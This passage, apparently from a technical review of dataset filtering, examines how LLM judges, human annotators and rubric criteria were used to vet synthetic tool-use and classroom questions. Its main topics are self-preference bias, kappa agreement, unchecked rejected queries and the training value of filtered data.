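| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average, but favored them less consistently in their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them lower scores. This can happen when a judge scores every model harshly but itself slightly less so. Removing the rubric barely changed the average ranking bias (1.26 places). Showing the judges which model had written each answer also made almost no difference, so hiding the names does little to prevent this bias.

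For a filter with a fixed pass mark, the scores matter more than the rankings. Gemini 3.7 Flash's bonus of 0.67 on the average adds more than 3 points to the sum of five scores, which is about the same as lowering the pass mark from 21 to 18. GPT-4o wrote every ITC query, so if it had been the judge, there would have been no other model's queries for it to rank too low. Its self-preference would mostly have made it lenient, and Zhang and Zhu could have offset that by raising the pass mark.

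A bonus that varied from query to query would have been harder to correct for. If a judge prefers text that it finds predictable, it will keep the most typical queries and discard the unusual ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found signs of this preference when judges compared pairs of responses. No judge saw its own text, but judges still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. A judge also found text from its own family about twice as predictable, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a weaker link with predictability and stronger ones with the length of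 the text and the judge's ability to recognise its own text. Whatever its cause, the family effect suggests that choosing another OpenAI model to judge GPT-4o's queries wouldn't have been enough to avoid the bias.

Making a rubric more precise does not always stop a judge from favoring its own responses. Pombal and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether a piece of code passes a test. For criteria that a response had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own responses and those of unrelated models. On coding problems, most judges were more lenient with themselves. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, though it judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On simpler formatting criteria, the bias was statistically clear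 for only two of twelve judges. Using a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Self-preference was about as strong with yes-or-no criteria as when the judge gave a single numerical score, and much weaker than when it compared two responses side by side.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own text down the most. A dataset maker who has to use the same model as writer and judge therefore can't correct for the bias without first measuring it for that model.

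Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no family preference. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded their own and each other's answers. GPT gave its own answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude's 0.886, while Claude gave GPT's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. The judges were given written scoring criteria for 18 of the questions and an official answer for 16. When Lin removed the detailed criteria on a subset of the questions, the judges agreed as well as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, the intraclass correlation between the judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and the scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. A generated query has no official answer, so the ITC judges lacked the guidance that did the most to keep Lin's judges consistent.

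## How human annotators checked the queries that passed

Zhang and Zhu had people review all 18,368 queries that passed the two judges. They recruited 100 annotators through a crowdsourcing platform and screened them in three stages. Applicants first had to show native-level command of their working language and an ability to follow how an API works. They then took an exam on the five scoring dimensions. Finally, they judged 20 queries that experts had already labelled, and only those who matched the experts on at least 90% of them qualified.

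While the annotators worked, Zhang and Zhu mixed in 1,500 expert-verified control queries without identifying them. Anyone whose accuracy on the controls fell below 85% left the project, and their recent work was discarded. At least two annotators reviewed each query independently, and expert linguists settled disputes. The review removed 828 queries (4.5%), leaving the 17,540 in the final dataset.

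An accuracy floor catches workers who approve everything without reading it only if the controls include enough bad queries, and Zhang and Zhu don't report how many theirs included. If the controls were like the rest of the pool, about 4.5% of them were bad, and a worker who approved everything would have been right 95.5% of the time, which was enough to avoid removal. The same worker would usually have passed the 20-query test too, since it would have contained about one bad query.

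The language screening probably also worked better for some languages than others. Ten of the 29 languages have fewer than 20 queries each in the final dataset, not enough to fill one test batch. Latin is one of these, with 16 queries, and native-level annotators for it are presumably scarce.

### Agreement between the annotators

Zhang and Zhu report Fleiss' kappa for each dimension:

| Dimension | Fleiss' kappa | Zhang and Zhu's label |
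|---|---|---|
| Linguistic applicability | 0.74 | Substantial |
| Relevance | 0.72 | Substantial |
| Clarity | 0.69 | Substantial |
| Practicality | 0.65 | Substantial |
| Specificity | 0.61 | Moderate |
| Overall | 0.68 | Substantial |

The label "moderate" for specificity looks like a mistake, because "substantial" normally starts at 0.61. It makes the result sound slightly worse than it is, but no other conclusion depends on the label. A more important concern is that the overall figure equals the plain average of the other five, so it may not measure how often annotators agreed on whether to keep a query, which is the decision that shaped the dataset.

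Zhang and Zhu attribute the low figure for specificity to the subjectivity of judging detailed API requirements. This is plausible, because an annotator has to know which details a service requires. "What's the weather in Lyon?" is specific enough for a service that reports current conditions, but not for one that needs a date. A native speaker can spot an awkward sentence without knowing anything about APIs. *KTRL+F* (2023), a dataset of queries for searching within documents, shows a similar pattern. Its annotators reached kappas of 0.55 and 0.45 on two questions about the queries themselves, and 0.72 when they checked the search targets against Wikipedia. The rubric's overlap between clarity and specificity probably lowered agreement too, since two annotators who notice the same fault might mark it down under different headings.

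But the dimensions could also fall in this order because queries failed some of them more often than others. Suppose the annotators gave pass-or-fail verdicts and disagreed on 2.75% of queries on every dimension. Kappa would still be 0.61 on a dimension where each annotator failed 3.7% of queries, and 0.74 on one where each failed 5.6%. Without the failure rates, nobody can tell whether the annotators disagreed more often about specificity.

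Annotators agreed most on linguistic applicability, with a score of 0.74. Zhang and Zhu take this as confirmation that requiring native speakers worked, but they had no non-native annotators for comparison. English and Chinese also make up 89% of the final dataset, so the score mostly reflects agreement in those two languages.

### What a kappa of 0.68 could mean

It's hard to translate these figures into numbers of disputed queries, because Zhang and Zhu don't state whether the annotators gave scores from 1 to 5 or simply passed and failed queries. As an illustration, assume that the verdict was pass or fail, that two annotators saw each query, and that each passed 95.5% of them. Chance agreement would be $0.955^2 + 0.045^2$, or 91.4%, and a kappa of 0.68 would require raw agreement of

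$$P_o = 0.914 + 0.68 \times (1 - 0.914) \approx 0.972$$

So the annotators would have agreed on about 97% of queries and disagreed on about 500, which the experts would have had to settle. But when one annotator failed a query, the other would have failed it too only about 69% of the time, which is still respectable for a check on crowd work.

If the annotators instead gave scores from 1 to 5 but used only 4 and 5, about equally often, raw agreement of 84% would have given the same kappa.

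*BLUEX v2* also measures how well its judge agreed with human reviewers. The judge's kappas with the two reviewers were 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers themselves. All of the ITC kappas compare human annotators with each other. They show that the human verdicts were fairly reproducible, as they must be to serve as a standard, but they aren't evidence about the model scores, because annotators could agree perfectly with one another and disagree with Claude and Gemini on every query.

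Agreement between Claude and Gemini is not reported, though it could have been calculated without extra labelling because both had already scored every query. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which filters synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks, reports this kind of comparison. Two judges, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, gave the same overall verdict on 91% of 100 records sampled before filtering.

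The sample was drawn before filtering, which affects how to interpret the 91% agreement. GLM-5.2 recorded 1,840 failures among 4,413 records. If each failed record had only one recorded reason and GPT-6 Sol was about equally strict, 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. If the sample had contained only ITC queries that had already passed, 91% agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts would have been no better than chance.

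### The queries nobody checked

Human annotators upheld 95.5% of the queries that both judges had passed and removed the other 4.5%, so a joint pass was usually right, at least by the annotators' standard. These figures have no sampling error because the annotators reviewed every pass. The removal rate is the most useful result of the human review, and it matters more than any kappa to anyone training a model on ITC.

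However, this estimate is for the judges' joint verdict, so it doesn't show how often each judge was right individually, or whether queries with perfect scores were better than those that barely passed. Zhang and Zhu could have tested whether higher scores meant better queries by comparing removal rates for high and low passing scores.

Nobody reviewed the 25,830 queries that the judges rejected, so there is no estimate of how many good ones the filter threw away. The possibilities are very wide:

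| Share of rejects that were actually good (assumed) | Good queries lost | Share of all good queries that the filter kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 2,583 | 87% |
| 25% | 6,458 | 73% |
| 50% | 12,915 | 58% |
| 100% | 25,830 | 40% |

All five rows are compatible with the 4.5% removal rate and with every kappa in the paper.

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, and it arises when doctors confirm diagnoses mainly in patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the same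 rates hold for the patients who had no biopsy, there are probably about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan really detects about 57%. This correction is possible because a few patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and ITC has no equivalent of those biopsies.

Other dataset makers have checked some of their rejects. For *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) generated questions about financial, legal, patent and Wikipedia texts and had GPT-5 Nano filter out the flawed ones. Researchers then judged 120 questions that had passed and 120 that had been rejected. They found flaws in 12 of the passes, but 59 of the rejects were fine. A check like ITC's, which covered only passes, would have found the 10% error rate among them but missed the wrongly rejected questions.

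*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) used two judges in turn to filter pairs of recorded conversations between users and AI agents. Each pair had a label for which conversation was better, and people checked the labels of 150 pairs sampled before filtering. They upheld the label in 14 of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected (39%), so that judge was mostly removing bad data. They upheld it in eight of the ten pairs that the second judge rejected, which is close to the 85% they upheld among pairs that passed both judges. Ten pairs is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the second judge was discarding data about as good as what it kept. ITC also required two judges to approve each query, and its second judge may have added little too.

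Rejecting more than half of the data can also be right. *BioGraphletQA* (Jonker, Martins and Matos, 2026) kept 45% of its generated biomedical question-answer pairs, close to ITC's 42%. A domain expert who didn't know which pairs the filter had accepted rated a sample on five-point scales. The accepted pairs scored well and the rejected ones poorly, but the sample included at most 29 rejected pairs and the expert was a co-author.

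Cho and Lee defend their strict filter by arguing that a flawed question harms a benchmark more than losing a good one does. This is reasonable for test data, but 90% of ITC is training data, where an occasional bad query probably does less harm. Good queries lost to the filter are easy to replace, unless most of them are unusual requests or in languages the judges handle badly.

### Sampling from every score level

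A better check would have people score a sample of queries from every level of the judges' scores, including the lowest, without seeing those scores. Since ITC had two judges, the sample should also include queries that only Claude passed and queries that only Gemini passed.

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) uses a similar design. A model scored documents from 0 to 5 on how much they disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-generation models. The authors then drew 230 items from across the score bands and document types, and two of the authors scored them using the same questions as the model, without seeing its answers. On the 80 items that both people scored, quadratically weighted kappa was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the model and the people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.19 to 0.02, so the model may have agreed with the people as much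 as they agreed with each other, or considerably less.

*RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect industrial anomalies, had experts check GPT-5's scoring on 370 questions. The researchers thought blind scoring on several dimensions would be too laborious, so they showed the experts GPT-5's score and explanation and asked whether they agreed. To limit the score's influence, they chose experts who hadn't helped prepare the questions, but the score could still sway these experts because they saw it before giving their own opinion.

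In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label the themes of conversation excerpts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions strongly affected the labels people chose, and didn't save time. Using the labels chosen with suggestions to evaluate language models significantly raised the models' measured performance.

A sample that covers all score levels evenly doesn't have the same mix as the full set of queries, so its raw averages are misleading. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about its own sample of emotional-support responses, which its researchers spread across a model's scores to test agreement and not to estimate how common each kind of response was. The remedy is to weight each score level by its real size. If level $h$ contains $N_h$ queries and people approve a share $g_h$ of those sampled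 from it, then

$$\text{share of good queries kept} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{passed}} N_h\, g_h}{\sum_{h} N_h\, g_h}$$

The estimated share of flawed questions that a filter catches can change a lot depending on how passed and rejected questions are weighted. Cho and Lee report that their filter caught 83.6% of flawed questions, but their sample had equal numbers of passed and rejected questions. If the filter had actually passed 80% of all questions, the same human verdicts would mean that it caught only 56% of the flawed ones.

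For ITC, such a sample would have shown roughly how many good queries the judges rejected and how well each judge agreed with people across the whole scale. It would also have shown how human approval rises with the score, and therefore where to set the pass mark. For example, if people approved 95% of queries that averaged 3.6, a pass mark above 3.6 would mostly have rejected good queries.

A random sample of 400 rejects would have been enough to estimate the share of good ones to within about five percentage points. With two reviews each, it would have added 800 reviews to the 36,736 or more that the annotators did, an increase of about 2%. Separate estimates for each score level or language would need a larger sample, because each of the 400 would represent about 65 rejected queries and a few changed verdicts could move the result. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one case instead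 of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%.

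## Yes-or-no criteria for tool-use instructions in ToolBench and ToolAlpaca

Iskander, Cohen and colleagues' *Quality Matters* (2024), which came out two years before ITC, judged tool-use instructions by yes-or-no criteria instead of a five-point rubric. Unlike Zhang and Zhu, they also compared the model's verdicts with human ones on unfiltered data, and trained models on the filtered data to see whether the filtering helped.

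OpenAI's ChatGPT largely wrote the ToolBench and ToolAlpaca datasets. Each example pairs an instruction with the API calls that are supposed to carry it out. ToolBench has 125,000 training examples based on about 16,000 real APIs, and one instruction may need up to five calls, sometimes to unrelated services. ToolAlpaca has 4,200 examples based on APIs with tidier, model-written documentation, and its instructions need only one or two calls.

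Iskander and colleagues defined three criteria for the instruction and three for the calls:

| Criterion | An example passes if | How ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The instruction gives every detail needed to carry it out | Extracted the required details and marked any that were missing |
| Coherence | The requests belong together and come in a sensible order | Judged each pair of neighbouring sentences |
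| Solvability | The available APIs can do what the user wants | Answered one direct question |
| Parameter alignment | The values in the calls match the instruction, with none missing or invented | Extracted the values, then compared them |
| Sufficiency | The calls cover every request | Answered one direct question |
| Minimality | No call is unnecessary | Answered one direct question |

Specificity and solvability together cover executability, which the ITC judges' prompt left out. Iskander and colleagues omitted fluency because almost every instruction they looked at was fluent.

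### Agreement between the human annotators

Iskander and colleagues annotated the data themselves, marking specificity and coherence from 1 to 3 and the other criteria yes or no. They all began with the same 20 ToolBench examples and discussed their differences. Average kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures were calculated from the labels before or after the discussion. If the labels were from after the discussion, the figures overstate how well the annotators agreed independently.

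Solvability had the lowest kappa even though it was a yes-or-no question, so a simple format doesn't guarantee agreement. But 20 examples are too few to rank the criteria. For example, if two annotators each call four of the 20 unsolvable, kappa is 0.38 when they have two in common and 0.69 when they have three.

The annotators then split up the work until they had labelled 50 examples from each training set. These labels were the standard for judging ChatGPT, and most of them probably represent only one annotator's opinion each.

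### Breaking up the question

Iskander and colleagues first asked ChatGPT directly. For specificity, they gave it a definition and worked examples and had it answer "specific" or "unspecific". On the 50 ToolBench examples, its accuracy was 0.54. It caught 36% of the unspecific instructions (recall), and 56% of those it flagged were unspecific (precision). F1, which combines the two, was 0.43. These rates imply that 25 of the 50 instructions were unspecific, and that ChatGPT caught nine of them and wrongly flagged seven specific ones. Kappa works out at 0.08, so ChatGPT did hardly better than guessing.

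The reworked prompt turned specificity into an extraction task. ChatGPT used the API documentation to work out which details a request needed, then copied each one from the instruction or marked it as missing. ChatGPT gave no verdict itself; the instruction passed if nothing was missing and failed otherwise. "Check the weather for my trip" would fail because it gives neither the place nor the date, but it could pass ITC's average even with a score of 1 for specificity.

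To check coherence, the new method split each instruction into sentences and had ChatGPT decide whether each sentence followed logically from the one before. If any sentence did not, the instruction failed. In one example from the prompt, a cryptocurrency trader asked for historical prices and then, for a holiday, a list of the subregions of North America.

ChatGPT checked parameter alignment using two prompts, one to extract the values from the instruction and one to compare them with the values in the API calls.

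Results on the same ToolBench examples were:

| Criterion | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Direct | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Specificity | Reworked | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | Direct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | Reworked | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Parameter alignment | Direct | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
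| Parameter alignment | Reworked | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The improvement for specificity is the most convincing. ChatGPT caught 21 of the 25 unspecific instructions, up from nine. It also flagged more instructions overall, 30 instead of 16, but that can't fully explain the gain because precision rose too. The yes-or-no format can't explain it, since the direct prompt already used that format.

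Iskander and colleagues say only that ChatGPT was better at traditional language-processing tasks. A likely reason is that the direct question combines several steps. The judge has to work out what the API needs, look for each item in the instruction, and decide whether any gap matters. It can skip a step and still give a plausible answer based on its general impression, which for a fluent instruction will usually be good. Writing down each value makes a missing one harder to overlook, and a fixed rule then produces the verdict, so a good impression can't make up for a missing date.

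The other two comparisons are less clear. For coherence, the reworked version caught only four more of 13 incoherent instructions, and because the direct prompt used a five-point scale, the rework changed the format as well as the question. For parameter alignment, the reworked version caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

The solvability question did not need to be broken up. ChatGPT answered it directly with an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.74. The question is closer to a single comparison between the requests and a list of functions. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore missing parameter values, which kept solvability separate from specificity.

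ChatGPT here is a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and a current model might do well with the direct questions. Some evidence suggests that stronger judges also benefit from breaking the judgement into criteria, though it concerns answers, not instructions. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 score models' answers. Its accuracy rose from 57% with a plain scoring prompt to 61% when it broke the judgement into criteria, and to 65% when it first derived the criteria by comparing answers from several models. When the answers it compared came from only one model, its accuracy was just 60%, so the choice of criteria also matters.

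When one failed check is enough to reject an instruction, splitting a question into several checks makes it more likely that a sound instruction is rejected. If ChatGPT wrongly rejects 5% of the joins between sentences, and its mistakes are independent, a sound instruction of two sentences has a 5% chance of being rejected and one of five sentences has a 19% chance. The filter would then remove more long instructions than short ones. Checking only neighbouring sentences can also miss what the instruction means as a whole. For example, the method rejected as incoherent a ToolAlpaca instruction from a user who is thinking of going to a park and wants to know the nearest bus stops.

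### How far to trust the validation

Iskander and colleagues compared the direct and reworked prompts on the same 50 ToolBench examples they used to report accuracy, which favors the prompts they chose. ToolAlpaca is a fairer test, and the specificity prompt still did well there, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.86. Coherence had a recall of 1.00 on ToolAlpaca, but judging by the accompanying figures, the sample contained only one incoherent instruction.

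The ToolBench sample also can't have been typical of the full training set, because the reworked prompt flagged 60% of the sample as unspecific but only 20.4% of the full set. The sample is good enough for comparing two prompts, but its error rates don't apply to the whole dataset.

Iskander and colleagues emphasise the combined verdict, under which an example is faulty if it fails any of the six criteria. On ToolBench, this verdict had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92. But people had found faults in more than 80% of the sample, so rejecting every example would have given an F1 of at least 0.90. The rates imply that at most nine of the 50 examples were sound and that ChatGPT rejected five of those sound examples.

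### Training on the filtered data

The automatic criteria flagged at least one fault in 84.0% of ToolBench and 44.8% of ToolAlpaca. To test whether these faults affected training, Iskander and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different selections from each dataset, using LLaMA for ToolBench and Vicuna for ToolAlpaca. They measured each model's pass rate, the share of test instructions it carried out adequately, as judged by ChatGPT.

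They also tried a selection method without a rubric, called in-context evaluation (ICE). They put one training example into the prompt of the model they wanted to train, gave the model seven test tasks, and scored its API calls by their similarity to the correct ones. An example gets a high ICE score if the model does well after seeing it.

| Training examples | ToolBench pass rate (95% interval) | ToolAlpaca pass rate (95% interval) |
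|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) | 0.48 (0.38–0.58) |
| Lowest ICE scores | 0.24 (0.20–0.28) | 0.48 (0.38–0.58) |
| Highest ICE scores | 0.43 (0.38–0.47) | 0.54 (0.44–0.64) |
| Passed the three instruction criteria | 0.49 (0.44–0.53) | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) |
| Passed all six criteria | 0.52 (0.47–0.56) | 0.54 (0.44–0.64) |
| Passed all six, with high ICE scores | 0.54 (0.49–0.58) | 0.55 (0.45–0.65) |
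| Full original training set | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) | 0.56 (0.46–0.66) |

Each selection had 10,000 examples for ToolBench, compared with 73,000 in the original training set, and 2,000 for ToolAlpaca, compared with 4,200. On ToolBench, the filter clearly beat random selection, and most of the gain came from the three instruction criteria. On ToolAlpaca, which was cleaner to begin with, all the intervals overlap, so the result is inconclusive.

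Vague instructions probably do harm because ChatGPT made up the missing values when it wrote the API calls. One instruction requests the weather for "a specific location" without naming it, and the call uses San Francisco. A model trained on such examples learns to make up values too. In both datasets, examples with unspecific instructions were more likely to have misaligned parameters.

The ToolBench test instructions had many of the same faults, so Iskander and colleagues reviewed 674 of them, repaired some, discarded others, and tested on the remaining 420. The test therefore contained only specific, coherent, solvable instructions, like the filtered training data. Real users also send vague requests, and the best response may be to ask for the missing detail. The test doesn't measure whether the filtered data made models better or worse at that.

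### Checklists and graded scales

SCAN, which generates test queries for subjects from coding to roleplay, also uses yes-or-no criteria but doesn't require a query to meet all of them. A model checks each query against seven criteria for its subject, and the query counts as high quality if it meets at least four. A query can pass while failing the three most important criteria, so this rule has the same flaw as ITC's average.

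Wang and colleagues had five people compare the generated queries that passed with real ones. They judged the generated queries better in 49% of comparisons, worse in 9%, and tied in the rest. This supports the process as a whole, but it doesn't show that four was the right number of criteria, because nobody compared queries that met four with queries that met three or seven.

OpenDataArena, a project to measure the value of training datasets, has a judge score an instruction and its output together from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt, which describes the scores in bands of two points. For clarity, 9–10 means that the instruction is unambiguous and the output covers all of it, 5–6 that the pair takes some effort to understand, and 1–2 that it is unintelligible or fundamentally flawed. For relevance, the bands range from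 an output that fully addresses the instruction to one that is completely irrelevant.

The prompt describes only five bands on its ten-point scale, so it doesn't distinguish a 9 from a 10. The clarity bands also cover the accuracy of the output, so a perfectly clear instruction can score 1 or 2 because its answer is wrong. The score therefore can't be used to filter instructions, since a low score can result from either a bad instruction or a bad answer.

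A checklist doesn't record how well or badly an instruction meets each criterion. Under the specificity criterion, an instruction missing one detail fails just like one missing every detail it needs, though a small edit would fix the first. A checklist also can't rank the examples that pass every item, so it gives no way to choose the best 10,000 when many pass. Iskander and colleagues had to pick at random among those that passed.

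A graded scale doesn't record why an instruction got its score. A 6 for clarity might result from an ambiguous word, a muddled structure or a slightly inaccurate answer, so the dataset maker can't tell which to fix. The scale also needs a pass mark, which people tend to choose by intuition.

It makes sense to check requirements with yes-or-no questions and then rank whatever passes on a graded scale. Gao and colleagues had a model give each mathematics problem a single yes-or-no verdict on whether it was complete, consistent and solvable. ChatGPT handled this kind of question, which covers several rules at once, badly when judging specificity. They then selected problems by difficulty, using two cut-offs instead of a ranking. They kept a problem only if a small model failed it in all four attempts and a stronger model solved it at least once in five.

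### Scores and training value

A filter that removes broken examples can help even if higher scores don't mean better training data among the examples that remain. The largest test of this is *OpenDataArena* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same base models on more than 120 public datasets, one at a time, and tested the results on 22 benchmarks. It also scored the datasets on many measures and calculated Spearman correlations between the scores and later performance. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps.

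For mathematics, instruction clarity had a correlation of −0.51 with performance, meaning that datasets with clearer questions tended to produce worse models. Instruction coherence also had a negative correlation, and instruction complexity was a poor predictor. Response length was a much better predictor for mathematics, with a correlation of 0.81, but for code its correlation was −0.29.

This doesn't mean that dataset makers should prefer muddled questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that clear prompts are often simple ones that need little reasoning. A dataset of school arithmetic will have clearer questions than one of olympiad problems and will teach a model less, but the clearer of two olympiad problems may still be the better one to keep. The correlations compare whole datasets, which differ in much besides clarity, so they don't establish how to choose questions within a dataset.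 They do show that a high average clarity score is no evidence that a dataset is valuable.

Gao and colleagues ran a test closer to a filter. From one pool of mathematics problems, they selected 100,000 in six different ways and trained a model on each selection:

| How they chose the problems | Average score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Failed by a smaller model in all four attempts | 44.7 |
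| Highest complexity score | 39.2 |
| Spread across topics | 38.4 |
| Random | 37.2 |
| Score based on how probable the answer was | 31.9 |
| Score for how likely a model was to need explicit reasoning | 24.0 |

Two of the scores did worse than random selection. The best method used a record of what a model got wrong instead of a quality score. That method needs a reliable answer to check against, which most generated user queries lack.

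None of these six methods used the ten-point rubric. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues combined the rubric with four other scores to select 500,000 examples from 20 leading datasets. The model trained on these examples averaged 58.1 when the scores had equal weights and 60.9 after they adjusted the weights, including halving the rubric's. A model trained on a mixture of the same size, made from datasets that had already produced good models, reached 65.6. The experiment didn't include a random selection from the same 20 datasets, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed, if anything.

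*DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 measures across six fields and three base models. No existing measure was reliable in every setting, and the correlations for some changed sign between settings, so they would sometimes have recommended the worse data. The most reliable measure was the paper's own, which ignores quality and calculates how closely a dataset's text resembles a sample from the target field. Its correlations were weak in finance and law, but each of those fields had only eight candidate datasets, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

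Variety matters too, but Iskander and colleagues left it out because they judged examples one at a time. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) check whether the calls in generated test data for tool-using agents accomplish the task, whether the data resemble real data, and how varied the data are. They found no single measure that was sufficient.

The value of an example also depends on the model that learns from it, and rubric scores don't reflect this. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write question-answer pairs from finance textbooks and added them to a general training set. Average finance scores fell from 57.8 to 44.4 for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rose from 15.1 to 28.4 for another, Llama-3.1-8B.

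## Classroom questions scored by three language models

Dataset makers mostly use five-point scores to decide which instructions to keep. *Instructional Goal-Aligned Question Generation for Student Evaluation in Virtual Lab Settings* (Knipper, Dey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses them to compare the models that wrote the questions. Three larger models scored the questions and no person did, so the paper's conclusions about quality depend entirely on those models' scores.

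A virtual lab is a computer simulation in which students run experiments, such as heating a gas and watching its pressure. In Knipper and colleagues' system, a teacher describes the aims of a lesson in a conversation, and a language model writes questions from a structured summary of those aims and of the simulation. The researchers used eight conversations about five physics-based simulations. For each conversation, they asked for seven types of question, from simple definitions to arguing for an interpretation, in five formats (multiple choice, multiple select, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and free response) and at four levels of detail in the prompt, for a total of 1,120 questions per model.

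The 19 writer models were open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, small enough that a school could run them itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 then scored the questions independently.

### The rubric and the scores

Each of the ten dimensions is a question that the judge answers on a scale from 1 ("absolutely not") to 5 ("yes, definitely"). The table quotes four of the questions and paraphrases the rest.

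| Dimension | What the judge decides | Lowest average for a writer model | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from bias | Whether the question avoids bias and leading language | 4.58 | 4.98 |
| Fluency | Whether it is grammatical and natural | 4.09 | 4.92 |
| Relevance | "Is the question directly related to the simulation and learning objectives?" | 3.99 | 4.69 |
| Clarity | "Is the question easy to interpret and understand?" | 3.68 | 4.73 |
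| Specificity | "Is the question sufficiently precise to elicit a focused response?" | 3.56 | 4.76 |
| Alignment | Whether it fits the goals of the lab | 3.52 | 4.44 |
| Feasibility | Whether the simulation supplies what a student needs to answer | 3.48 | 4.45 |
| Practicality | "Would this question be useful in a real instructional context?" | 3.35 | 4.45 |
| Correctness | Whether the information in it is accurate | 3.26 | 4.75 |
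| Critical thinking | Whether it encourages deeper reasoning | 2.69 | 4.45 |

These definitions avoid two problems in the ITC rubric. One is that the ITC rubric gave practicality two meanings, which are separate dimensions here, feasibility and practicality. The judges scored these dimensions differently. True/false questions averaged 3.91 for practicality and 4.20 for feasibility, while free-response questions averaged 4.46 for practicality and 4.13 for feasibility.

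Clarity and specificity, which were nearly the same in ITC's prompt, also received different scores here. Free-response questions scored higher for clarity (4.63) than for specificity (4.25), and the order was reversed for multiple-select questions (4.40 and 4.59). This makes sense, because an essay question can be easy to understand and still leave the answer open. So the ten scores weren't just repeats of one general impression, at least when averaged over many questions.

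The scale is less well designed. "Yes, definitely" expresses certainty as well as degree, so a 4 for clarity could mean that the question is fairly clear or that the judge is fairly sure it's clear.

### Dimensions near the ceiling

A dimension has a ceiling effect when nearly every item scores close to the top, which makes it hard to tell good items from better ones. Freedom from bias is the obvious example. If a writer model averages 4.95 on it, at most 5% of its scores can be below 5, and at most 1.25% can be 1s.

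Such a dimension can still pick out a rare bad question, since a 2 stands out among the 5s. It can also identify very weak writers. The three lowest averages for freedom from bias (4.58, 4.68 and 4.78) belong to models with 1, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The other 16 models all average between 4.89 and 4.98, a range equivalent to a one-point drop in about nine of every 100 scores. With hundreds of questions per model, these differences may be more than noise, but they are a poor reason to choose one writer over another.

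Critical thinking scores have the most room to vary, but the highest average is misleading. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 4.45, and the next highest model averaged 3.51. However, a program could read only 23% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's outputs, and those contained only one of the five formats, so its average covers about 51 of 1,120 questions.

 

Question format makes a large difference to critical-thinking scores. Free-response questions averaged 4.22, while fill-in-the-blank questions averaged 2.59. LLaMA-3.1-8B's one surviving format was probably free response. If so, its score reflects which questions survived more than how well the model writes.

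High scores can also come from the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had already chosen the better one. Each judge scored the responses separately on a five-point scale. Llama 70B gave the better response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, so ties were common.

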